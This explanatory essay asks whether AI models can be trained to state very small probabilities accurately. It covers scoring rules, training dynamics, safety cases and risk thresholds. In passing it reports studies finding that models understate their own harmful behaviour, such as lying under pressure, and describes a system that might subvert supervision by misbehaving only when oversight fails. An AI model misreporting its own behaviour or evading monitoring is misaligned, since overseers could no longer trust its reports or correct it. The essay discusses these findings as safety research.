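# Can AI systems be trained to report very small probabilities accurately?

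## What a report of one in a million claims

A language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants like ChatGPT, can state a probability by writing out a number, such as 30% or one in a million. AI safety researchers want to know whether training can make the very small numbers trustworthy, so that a model's "one in a million" reliably means something different from its "one in a thousand", and how anyone could check. This question builds on older work in statistics and weather forecasting, where people were already scoring probability forecasts in 1950.

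Failure rates of one in a thousand and one in a million both sound like "almost never". But an assistant that answers a billion queries a day would fail a million times a day at the first rate and a thousand times a day at the second. ChatGPT had passed that volume by mid-2025, with about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A year later OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

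For some failures, whether one ever happens matters more than how many happen each day. If each query fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, that chance is about 63% after a million queries and above 99.99% after ten million. Parulekar and Liu (2026) make this point in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warning that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties.

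Tests before release are much smaller by comparison, typically with hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A model that fails once in a thousand queries has a 37% chance of passing a thousand-query test without a failure. A clean result therefore does little to distinguish it from a model that is a thousand times safer, and estimating a failure rate that low requires another method.

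### Frequency and belief

A probability can be a frequency, or the share of cases in a specified set in which an event occurs. It can also be a degree of belief, or how strongly someone expects a single event, which they might reveal through the odds at which they would bet. Both follow the same rules of arithmetic. Anyone with the set and enough time can check a frequency by counting, but a single event provides only one outcome against which to check a belief.

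People often confuse the two, and even professionals leave out the information needed to tell them apart. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. Two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading, but in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan the most common answer was that it will rain for 30% of the time. Gigerenzer and his colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of cases that the percentage refers to. They also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in every ten would have one, but many patients thought he meant 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

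A failure rate of "one in a million" for an AI system is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the rate is per query, per conversation, per user or per year. Someone who sends three messages a day sends about 1,100 in a year. If one message in a million goes wrong, that person's chance of meeting a failure during the year is roughly one in a thousand. Both figures accurately describe the same model, though they differ by a factor of about a thousand.

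### What the number is about

Reports of small probabilities come in three kinds, which differ in whether there is a *reference probability*, a value that someone has computed or measured independently and can compare with the report.

**The failure rate of a given model on given inputs.** This is a frequency, and Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define it exactly. Take an input distribution D, a rule that says which inputs turn up and how often. Take a model M, and a test C that returns 1 if an output has the property in question and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then

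Pr over x drawn from D of [ C(M(x)) = 1 ].

Anyone with the model can, at least in principle, get a reference probability by drawing inputs and counting. Wu and Hilton did this for three small models. They ran each one on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution they studied and recorded how often a particular token, a word or piece of a word, was the model's top choice. They kept tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At the bottom of that range, even 4.3 billion draws yield only about four hits, so the reference value itself could easily be off by half.

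In Wu and Hilton's setup, the model always gives the same output to the same input, so only the choice of input is random. Deployed assistants usually pick their words partly at random, so the same jailbreak prompt (one written to get round a model's safeguards) may fail nine hundred times and succeed on the next try. Jones and colleagues therefore use the *elicitation probability*, the probability that one fixed query produces a specified behaviour when the model's output is sampled.

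The phrase "given inputs" limits the claim to inputs drawn from D. Real users don't draw their questions from a formula, and an attacker looks for the inputs that D makes rare. A failure rate of one in a million on D can be correct and still be a poor guide to the rate during a week in which a jailbreak spreads online.

**A model's judgement about an event in the world.** How well this judgement can be checked depends on the event. The chance that twenty fair coin tosses all come up heads is exactly 1 in 1,048,576. Nobody can compute the true chance of rain tomorrow, but records of similar days provide an estimate. For the chance that AI will destroy humanity, there is neither a formula nor a set of similar cases. People in the field call their guesses at this p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%,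 while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any such guess a wild one and thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. No existing measurement could settle which of them is closer, and they may not even mean the same event, since some people use "doom" for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

**A model's judgement about its own future behaviour** can concern the same quantity as a failure rate, but the model states the number without anyone sampling or analysing anything. If a tester can set up the situations in question, a reference probability exists, because the tester can run the model in them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own rates with measured rates across nine evaluations of behaviour such as caving to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking policy. When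 the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation was +0.04, or hardly any. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to +0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at +0.28. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back, one model predicted 0% for every subject.

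Those behaviours were common enough to measure by ordinary repeated sampling, and a correlation shows only whether a model ranks situations correctly. The result therefore doesn't directly test one-in-a-million claims, but it gives little reason for optimism about them. Testers may also be unable to stage the cases that worry people most. The UK AI Security Institute's *Probabilistic Methods* notes that a system trying to subvert supervision might misbehave only on the rare occasions when supervision will predictably fail. If testers can't reproduce such an occasion, the model's forecast is a judgement about a one-off event, and they have nothing to compare it to.

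### Checking a forecast against what happens

Where no reference probability exists, a reported probability can only be checked against outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The 30% is the *stated probability*, and the *outcome* is recorded as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Neither outcome shows that the forecaster was wrong.

The forecaster has good *calibration* if, over many days, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance, on about 10% of the days given 10%, and so on. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

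A scoring rule deals with this by grading each forecast against its outcome, so that a forecaster gains by telling wet days from dry ones. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, in units called nats. Lower is better for both. (Some authors flip the signs, including MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, a short introduction to the subject.) Suppose the true chance of rain is 30%:

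| Stated probability | Brier score: rain / dry | Average Brier score | Log score: rain / dry | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 / 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.30 / 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.49 / 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.20 / 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.69 |

The forecaster who said 30% scores worse than the one who said 50% on a wet day, and worse than the one who said 10% on a dry day. But 30% has the best average under either score, even compared with numbers not in the table. A scoring rule is called *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

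Many sensible-looking scoring rules don't encourage honest forecasts. One example is a rule that penalizes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30% and reports p, the penalty is 1 − p if it rains and p if it doesn't, for an average of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting that it won't rain. Under the same rule, anyone asked about a rare disaster does best by reporting that it will never happen.

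A forecaster who reports 0% for something that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. The Brier score never goes above 1. Properness guarantees only that honest reports score best on average, not by how much, and near zero the advantage can be tiny.

### Where the number enters a safety case

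In practice, people want small probabilities largely to decide whether to release a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a *safety case* as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that releasing a system in a particular way would be safe enough. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* shows how to build one for the risk of cyberattacks involving the most advanced AI models. The main claim is that the model lacks capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk, and the template breaks this down into increasingly specific sub-claims, with evidence for each.

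An argument of that form can work without a tiny probability, because it rests on what the model is unable to do. The developer needs a tiny probability when the model is able to do the thing in question and the argument has to be that it almost never will.

A risk threshold is one way to decide how rare a failure must be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a statement of how much risk would be too much. In the paper's example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using the system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper leaves the amounts blank, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the limit is one percentage point a year, and the developer expects 10,000 requests a year from people who could and would carry out such an attack if the model gave them working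 help. If the model gives that help once in a million requests, the yearly risk is about 1%, which is right at the limit. If it does so once in a thousand, the expected number of successful requests is ten a year, and an attack is almost certain. A thousand-query test could not establish that the rate is as low as one in a million.

Few developers currently argue this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies rely on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, whereas the American aviation regulator sets an acceptable frequency for catastrophic accidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates in numbers or in words, including an entry such as "probability: unlikely", which would cover both one in a thousand and one in a million. AISI says it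 does not yet know how to word the top-level claim of a safety case or how to quantify confidence in the arguments that support it.

### What "accurate" has to mean

Reporting a probability of one in a thousand when the truth is one in a million is an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Reporting a 31% chance of rain when the truth is 30% is an error about ten times as large, and nobody would complain about it. But if there are a billion chances to fail each day, the first error means planning for a million failures when there will be about a thousand. The opposite error, reporting one in a million when the truth is one in a thousand, means planning for a thousand failures and getting about a million.

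Small probability estimates are best judged by their ratio to the true probability. An estimate is within a factor of ten if it is between a tenth of the true value and ten times it, which means their base-10 logarithms differ by at most 1. Jones and colleagues report errors on this logarithmic scale as well as plain differences, because the difference between two small numbers is tiny even when one is many times the other. Wu and Hilton also judge an estimate by its ratio to the true value. They want a method to do well over the whole range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and squared error would depend mostly on the most common events. An estimate of exactly zero fails this standard whenever the true probability is above zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

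The ratio doesn't show whether an underestimate or an overestimate is worse. Jones and colleagues note that an underestimate gives developers a false sense of security. Parulekar and Liu mention that overestimates lead to false alarms and misdirected auditing effort. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably accept an estimate ten times too high but not one ten times too low.

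To check whether a reported probability is within a factor of ten of the right one, someone needs a reference value to compare it with. They can calculate one for the coin tosses, or estimate one for a model's failure rate if they can sample enough inputs. For p(doom), "within a factor of ten" still has a meaning if there is a right degree of belief given the evidence, but nobody can measure how far off a particular answer is.

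## How much a scoring rule pays for accuracy near zero

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q but states a different probability p will score worse on average than if they had stated q. The gap between the two average scores is the *expected loss from misreporting*.

Under the Brier score, the forecaster gets (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The average is

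q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A forecaster who reports the true probability q still has an average loss of q(1 − q), because knowing the probability isn't enough to predict each outcome. Subtracting this term leaves an expected loss of (p − q)². Machete (2012) points out in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that this penalizes an overestimate exactly as much as an underestimate of the same size. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits Savage with showing in 1971 that no other scoring rule for yes-or-no events has this symmetry.

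Under the log score, the average is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Subtracting what an honest forecaster would average gives

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which statisticians know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here is what both formulas give for confusing one in a thousand with one in a million, with a slightly wrong rain forecast for comparison:

| True probability | Stated probability | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, log (nats) |
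|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00099 |
| 30% | 31% | 0.0001 | 0.00024 |

The Brier score penalizes a rain forecast that is off by one percentage point a hundred times as heavily as a rare-event forecast that is off by a factor of a thousand. The log score penalizes a thousandfold underestimate of the rare event about 25 times as heavily as the rain error, and a thousandfold overestimate about four times as heavily.

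The Brier score barely separates a forecast of one in a thousand from a forecast of one in a million. Suppose the true probability is one in a thousand, and one forecaster reports that while a second reports one in a million. When the event happens, both get close to the worst possible score of 1 (0.998 and 0.999998), because both were almost certain that it wouldn't. The first forecaster gains only 0.002 on the second from that case. In each of the 999 cases where the event doesn't happen, the second does better by 0.000001. After all thousand cases the first is ahead by only about 0.001, so even a slight competing reward for sounding reassuring could outweigh the lead. Under the log score, the penalty when the event happens is 6.9 nats for the first forecaster and 13.8 for the second, and the second recovers only about 1 nat over the other 999 cases.

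A low Brier score for a rare event is therefore weak evidence of an accurate forecast. Someone who always says zero about this one-in-a-thousand event averages 0.001, and someone who states the exact rate averages 0.000999. Both scores are far better than the 0.21 that a forecaster averages by correctly giving rain a 30% chance. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns against comparing scores across data sets with different mixes of outcomes and against treating a low score as proof of good calibration.

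### Being wrong by a factor

If the stated probability p is m times the true probability q, the Brier loss is q²(m − 1)². For small probabilities, the log score loss is approximately q(m − 1 − ln m), because ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small.

For an error of a given factor, the expected penalty is roughly proportional to the true probability q under the log score and to q² under the Brier score. If an event becomes ten times rarer, the penalty therefore falls to a tenth under the log score and a hundredth under the Brier score. When the true probability is one in a million, a tenfold underestimate carries an expected penalty of about 1.4 millionths of a nat under the log score, or 0.8 trillionths of a point under the Brier score.

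The rest of each formula depends only on the factor:

| Stated ÷ true (m) | Brier: (m − 1)² | Log: m − 1 − ln m |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 1/10 | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 81 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | 992 |

Under the Brier score, underestimating a true probability q adds at most q² to the expected penalty, even if the forecast is zero. Under the log score, the added penalty has no limit, but it grows slowly, by about 2.3q for each further factor of ten. Both rules also penalize overestimating by a given factor more than underestimating by it. At a factor of ten, the penalty for overestimating is 100 times as large under the Brier score and about five times as large under the log score. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want underestimates to be penalized more.

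*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that proper scoring rules commonly penalize overestimates and underestimates differently. For the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the paper proves that the log score penalizes overestimating the rate by a given factor more than underestimating it by the same factor. Forecasting m times the true rate adds an expected loss equal to the true rate times m − 1 − ln m. The direction of the imbalance depends on what the forecaster is estimating. For the spread of a normal distribution, underestimating by a given factor receives the larger penalty.

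These imbalances can change how forecasters rank. Buchweitz and colleagues used the log score and a common alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, to rank ten leading teams that had forecast Covid-19 deaths in the United States. The four teams with the widest forecasts placed two positions higher on average under the log score.

Machete found that the log score favours the more cautious of two wrong forecasts, which for a rare event means the higher one. This is compatible with the Poisson result because he compared errors of equal absolute size. If the true probability is 10 in 10,000, forecasts of 19 and 1 in 10,000 are both off by 9 in 10,000, but the higher forecast is wrong by a factor of less than two and the lower one by a factor of ten. Their expected penalties are 0.00026 and 0.0014 nats, respectively.

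Forecasters don't know the true probability, so they have to weigh the loss from reporting too low a number against the loss from reporting too high a one. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in ten million, and reports one in a million, the midpoint on a log scale. Compared with reporting the true rate, the expected score falls by about 14 millionths of a nat if the higher rate is true, but by only 0.7 millionths if the lower one is. The forecaster therefore does better to report a higher number, and the best report is the average of the two rates, about five in a million.

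Buchweitz and colleagues call this kind of adjustment hedging and study it for forecasters who suspect that conditions have changed since they gathered their data. For a single yes-or-no event, though, the adjusted number is the honest probability and also the best report under the Brier score. Someone who says "one in a million, give or take a factor of ten" should usually have stated a larger number.

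### How long training takes to reach one in a million

A neural network typically computes an unrestricted number z, called a logit, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves z a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the size of each step is proportional to the slope of the loss.

The simplest case to calculate has one freely adjustable logit and an event that never occurs in training. The log loss is then −ln(1 − p) and the Brier loss is p². Their slopes with respect to z are p and 2p²(1 − p), so the push towards zero weakens as p shrinks, and under the Brier score it weakens with the square of p. Since a small change in z changes p by about p times as much,

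- log score: dp/dt ≈ −p², which gives p ≈ 1/t;
- Brier score: dp/dt ≈ −2p³, which gives p ≈ 1/(2√t).

Training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the setting that scales each step.

| Target | Training time, log score | Training time, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 250,000,000,000 |

Under the log score, lowering a model's reported probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes a thousand times as long in training as reaching one in a thousand did. Under the Brier score, it takes a million times as long.

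The same method shows how hard it is to correct a probability that has fallen too low. Suppose an event happens once in a thousand cases, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million. Under the log score, the average slope is p − q, so the size of the correction depends on how wrong the model is, and the probability rises to half its correct value in about 7,000 units of time. Under the Brier score, the slope is also multiplied by about 2p, so the model learns almost nothing when the event happens, and the same rise takes about 500 million units.

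These figures assume plain gradient descent with small steps, a constant learning rate, updates averaged over many outcomes, and a logit that no other training example affects. Real models share parameters across questions, so learning to give tiny probabilities in one setting might carry over to another. Developers also commonly use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step according to the size of recent gradients and could change these times considerably. The calculation is better evidence of how weak the training signal is than of how long a real training run would take.

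The two rates appear in a richer model. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, analysed a classifier that learns to pick the right one of K labels, using an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent. Without noise in the data, the log loss late in training falls in proportion to K/t. If the classifier trains on squared error instead, the late rate slows to 1/√t. They also found that the time needed to learn a label is inversely proportional to how often it appears. If the same holds for kinds of question, the times in the table would be a thousand times longer for a kind that makes up one training example in a thousand.

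### Is a forecast of zero really so bad?

Meteorologists were arguing about how the Brier score treats small probabilities long before anyone used it to train language models. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) imagined an event that happens one time in ten, with one forecaster who always says 0 and another who always says 1/4. Their expected losses are 0.01 and 0.0225 higher than that of a forecaster who says 1/10, so the forecaster who says 0 beats the one who says 1/4 by 0.0125. Jewson thought this was plainly the wrong result, because a forecast of 0 rules out something that happens fairly often, while 1/4 is merely inexact. The forecast of 0 also wins when the true probability is 1/1,000 and the other forecast is 1/400. He concluded that meteorologists should abandon the Brier score and compare forecasters by likelihood, the probability each gave to all the observed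 outcomes together. This ranks forecasters in the same order as their total log scores.

Jewson admitted that he was appealing to intuition and couldn't prove the Brier score wrong. One way to test the intuition is to calculate how much people would lose by acting on each forecast. Suppose they can take a precaution that costs a fraction c of the loss it would prevent. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss, here 10%, is above c. People who hear "0" never take it, which is a mistake if c is below 10%. People who hear "25%" take it whenever c is below 25%, which is a mistake if c is between 10% and 25%. On average, either mistake costs them the difference between c and 10%, multiplied by the loss.

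If every value of c from 0 to 1 is equally common, the average cost of these mistakes is 0.005 for the forecast of 0 and 0.01125 for the forecast of 25%. Each is exactly half of that forecast's Brier loss. This is because the Brier score amounts to the cost of bad decisions averaged evenly over all values of c, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They trace the idea back to the 1960s. For such a population of users, the forecast of 0 is less harmful, and Jewson's intuition is mistaken.

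But few people who care about rare disasters face decisions spread evenly like that. The difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters only for precautions that cost between a millionth and a thousandth of the loss. These make up 0.1% of the range from 0 to 1, so the Brier score gives them almost no weight, although a cheap safeguard against a catastrophe could easily be one of them. Flores and colleagues show that the log score weights decisions by 1/(c(1 − c)), where c is the precaution's cost as a fraction of the loss. This gives about the same weight to each tenfold range of small c. A forecast of zero therefore gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, because people relying on it would wrongly skip every precaution, however cheap, and there are infinitely many of these tenfold ranges as c approaches zero. Some scoring rules for rare events use other weightings.

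Jewson deliberately left decisions out of his argument because he was writing about users who don't yet know what they will have to decide. But any proper scoring rule implies some weighting over the decisions those users might face, and his objection to forecasts of zero makes sense if cheap precautions against large losses get much of the weight. On that reading, his complaint is a good reason not to rely on the Brier score for safety work, but not a reason for everyone to stop using it.

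The log score doesn't fully match his intuition either. If the first forecaster says 3% instead of 0, that is too low by more than a factor of three, while 25% is too high by a factor of two and a half. Yet 3% scores better under both rules, with a log loss of 0.053 nats against 0.072 for 25%. Under the log score, 25% does better only when the lower forecast is below about 2.3%.

Jewson also says that the likelihood favours 1/4 over 0 in every sample, which isn't true of samples in which the event never happens. In those, the forecaster who says 0 has a perfect likelihood of 1, and so the best possible log score. This would happen in about 35% of samples of ten trials and, in his rarer example with a true probability of 1/1,000, in 37% of samples of a thousand trials.

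Statisticians disagree about whether this infinite penalty is desirable. Buchweitz and colleagues cite Benedetti's argument that it makes forecasters think carefully about every possible event, and Selten's objection that forecasters would have to invent arbitrary small numbers just to avoid it. Selten's objection applies directly to reports of one in a million, because a forecaster may choose such a number only to avoid the penalty, without estimating how likely the event is.

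### Making precision worth its cost

So far the forecaster has already had a belief and only had to decide whether to report it. But finding out whether a small probability is one in a thousand or one in a million takes work, and a proper scoring rule may not pay enough for anyone to do it. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An expert must state the probability that the coin will land heads tomorrow, and today can flip it as many times as they like at a cost of c per flip. After n flips and k heads, their best estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). An expert who says 1/2 without flipping the coin is being honest, and a proper rule gives them no reason to say anything else, but their answer is imprecise.

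The expert should keep flipping for as long as one more flip raises the expected reward by more than c. Let R(p) be the expected reward of an honest expert who believes the probability is p. One more flip nudges the estimate up or down, and the more sharply R curves, the more those nudges are worth on average. After n flips, the gain from another is about p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2n²), where R″ measures the curvature. The expert therefore stops after about

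n ≈ √( p(1 − p)R″(p) / (2c) ) flips.

For the Brier score, R″ is constant, so the expert flips the coin fewer times as p approaches zero. For the log score, R″ is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels the other terms, so the expert flips every coin about the same number of times.

To compare the rules fairly, we scale both so that an expert who knew every coin's bias would earn 1 on average, and one who always said 1/2 would earn 0. If each flip costs 0.00000003, then by the formula an expert paid under the Brier score would flip a fair coin about 10,000 times, but a coin that lands heads 1% of the time only about 2,000 times. Under the log score, the expert would flip either coin about 9,300 times. For the 1% coin, the expert's typical error would be about 22% of the true value under the Brier score and 10% under the log score. The formula is an approximation for when flips cost little,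 and it is inaccurate for biases very close to 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply to a one-in-a-million coin at this cost per flip.

Neyman and colleagues then turn this into a single number for each scoring rule. The typical error after n flips is about √(p(1 − p)/n). Substituting the number of flips and averaging over all coins gives an error proportional to c^(1/4) times

∫₀¹ ( x(1 − x) / R″(x) )^(1/4) dx.

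This integral is called the incentivization index, and a lower value means a smaller average error. The log score has an index of 0.260, the Brier score 0.279, and the spherical score, another common rule, 0.296. The lowest possible value is 0.253.

On this index, the log score is only about 7% better than the Brier score. But the index averages absolute errors over coins of every bias, and only one coin in a thousand has a chance of heads below one in a thousand. A rule could therefore do very well on the index while giving experts no reason to tell those coins apart.

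The guarantee of honesty assumes that forecasters care only about their average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and whose pay follows a version of the Brier score. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% earns 75 whatever happens, and an analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer that. If forecasters shaded their reports on rare events towards 50% in this way, they would overstate their probability. Bickel found that this distortion is often small, and that in many situations it affects the log score least.

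Liu and Saona mainly ask which rule would persuade someone to do the most expensive research when rewards must stay between 0 and 1. One of the best rules for this offers the same rewards for every report below the prior, the probability the forecaster held before doing the research. If the prior is one in a thousand, a forecaster whose research points to one in two thousand is offered the same rewards as one whose research points to one in a million. Neither can gain by lying, but they also have no incentive to report how far below the prior their estimates are.

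Any proper rule whose rewards stay between 0 and 1 is also limited in how much it can reward that distinction. Suppose that reporting q instead of p changes the reward by A if the event happens and by B if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes p can't expect to gain from reporting q, so pA + (1 − p)B is at most zero. A forecaster who believes q therefore has an expected gain of at most A(q − p)/(1 − p) from reporting q instead of p. Since A lies between −1 and 1, this gain can't exceed |q − p|/(1 − p). For one in a thousand and one in a million, the limit is about 0.001 in either direction. The gain under the Brier score is about a thousandth of that. The log score can give an expected penalty of 0.0059 nats for reporting one in a million when the forecaster believes one in a thousand, but only because its penalties have no upper limit.

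## Scoring rules designed for rare events

One way to design a scoring rule that distinguishes one in a thousand from one in a million is to start with the decisions that depend on the difference and derive the penalties from them. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) show that every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of simple rules, each based on the decision whether to take a single precaution. They trace the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Savage (1971), and credit Schervish (1989) with its most general form.

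Suppose a precaution costs a fraction c of the loss it would prevent, and people take it whenever the stated probability is above c. A simple scoring rule penalizes the forecaster by c if people take the precaution and the event doesn't happen, and by 1 − c if they skip it and the event does. The expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability is on the same side of c as the true one. An honest report is on the correct side of every c, so it also minimizes the expected penalty under a weighted sum of these rules, whatever weight the designer gives each value of c.

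A weight function ω(t) records how much weight goes to precautions with cost t. A forecaster who states p then receives a penalty of

- ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) ω(t) dt if the event happens;
- ∫₀ᵖ t ω(t) dt if it doesn't.

When the true probability is q, the expected loss from misreporting is

∫ (t − q) ω(t) dt, taken from q to p.

A constant weight gives the Brier score, up to a scaling factor, and a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score. Only the weight between the true and stated probabilities affects the expected penalty for misstating a probability. So to penalize confusing one in a million with one in a thousand, a designer has to put weight between those two numbers, where the Brier score has almost none.

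The choice of weights can change how forecasters rank. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people who forecast the same 21 world events. The Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, and one person who tended to give extreme answers came third under the Brier score and last under the log score. They also compared 624 forecasters with the average forecast on the questions each had answered. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier score, but only 333 under a rule that put most of its weight on low probabilities. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change but did badly when a change occurred.

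Proper scoring rules encourage forecasters to be honest, as Merkle and Steyvers point out, but they constrain the person choosing the rule much less. A developer who picks a rule after seeing the results could choose the one that makes its own estimates look best.

### Scoring against a base rate

Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, noted that the usual scoring rules are symmetric around 50%, where even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets the worst expected score. He developed asymmetric rules to measure skill better and make scores more comparable between situations. He tried a quadratic one on rain and snow forecasts from the US National Weather Service. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, calls the forecast with the worst expected score the rule's baseline. For a rare event, a natural baseline is the base rate, which anyone can state without knowing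 about the particular case.

One quadratic rule takes the improvement in Brier score over always reporting the base rate b, and divides it by b² if the report is below b or by (1 − b)² if it is above. Reporting b earns 0, and being certain and right earns 1. If b is one in a thousand, differences in Brier score count about a million times as much for reports below b as for reports above it.

Under this rule, a forecaster who says "one in a million" gains almost 1 point each time the event doesn't happen and loses about 2,000 points if it does. If one in a million is correct, the average score is 0.998, compared with 0 for repeating the base rate. The Brier score would be almost the same for both forecasts. But the weight is constant below the baseline, so the rule is a magnified Brier score there. Saying one in a million when the truth is one in ten million lowers the average score by less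 than a millionth of a point.

Changing a scoring rule's baseline doesn't necessarily change how much weight the rule gives to different probabilities. Forbes shows that subtracting the baseline forecast's own score from any strictly proper rule gives an equivalent rule with the desired baseline. Merkle and Steyvers similarly found that the baseline has no effect on how forecasters rank in the quadratic version of a well-known family of rules with adjustable baselines.

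Some ways of using a baseline also remove the incentive to be honest. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which divides the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecaster would have made. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. Suppose the reference forecast is one in a thousand, the forecaster agrees with it, and the Brier skill score is computed on a single forecast. The divisor is close to 1 if the event happens but only a millionth if it doesn't, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about one in a billion. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

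### Weights that keep growing towards zero

To distinguish small probabilities of every size, the weight has to keep rising as t falls. A convenient choice is ω(t) = t^(−α), where a larger α puts more weight near zero. If the stated probability is m times the true probability q, the expected loss is q^(2−α) multiplied by a number that depends only on m and α:

| α | Multiply by | 10 times too high | 10 times too low | 1,000 times too high | 1,000 times too low |
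|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q² | 40.5 | 0.41 | 499,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | q | 6.7 | 1.4 | 992 | 5.9 |
| 1.5 | √q | 3.0 | 3.0 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 992 |
| 3 | 1/q | 0.41 | 40.5 | 0.50 | 499,000 |

At α = 0 the loss is half the squared error, and at α = 1 it matches the log score for small probabilities. At α = 1.5 the loss is 2√q(√m + 1/√m − 2), which doesn't change when m is replaced by 1/m, so over- and underestimates by the same factor have equal loss. The loss is larger for overestimates when α is below 1.5 and for underestimates when α is above 1.5. Replacing α with 3 − α swaps the two kinds of error, so the table's "too high" entries read from the top match its "too low" entries read from the bottom.

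At α = 2 the factor in front disappears, leaving the Itakura–Saito loss,

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the stated one. A thousandfold overestimate gives a loss of about 5.9 and a thousandfold underestimate about 992, whether the true probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used this loss to compare methods for estimating the probabilities of rare model outputs.

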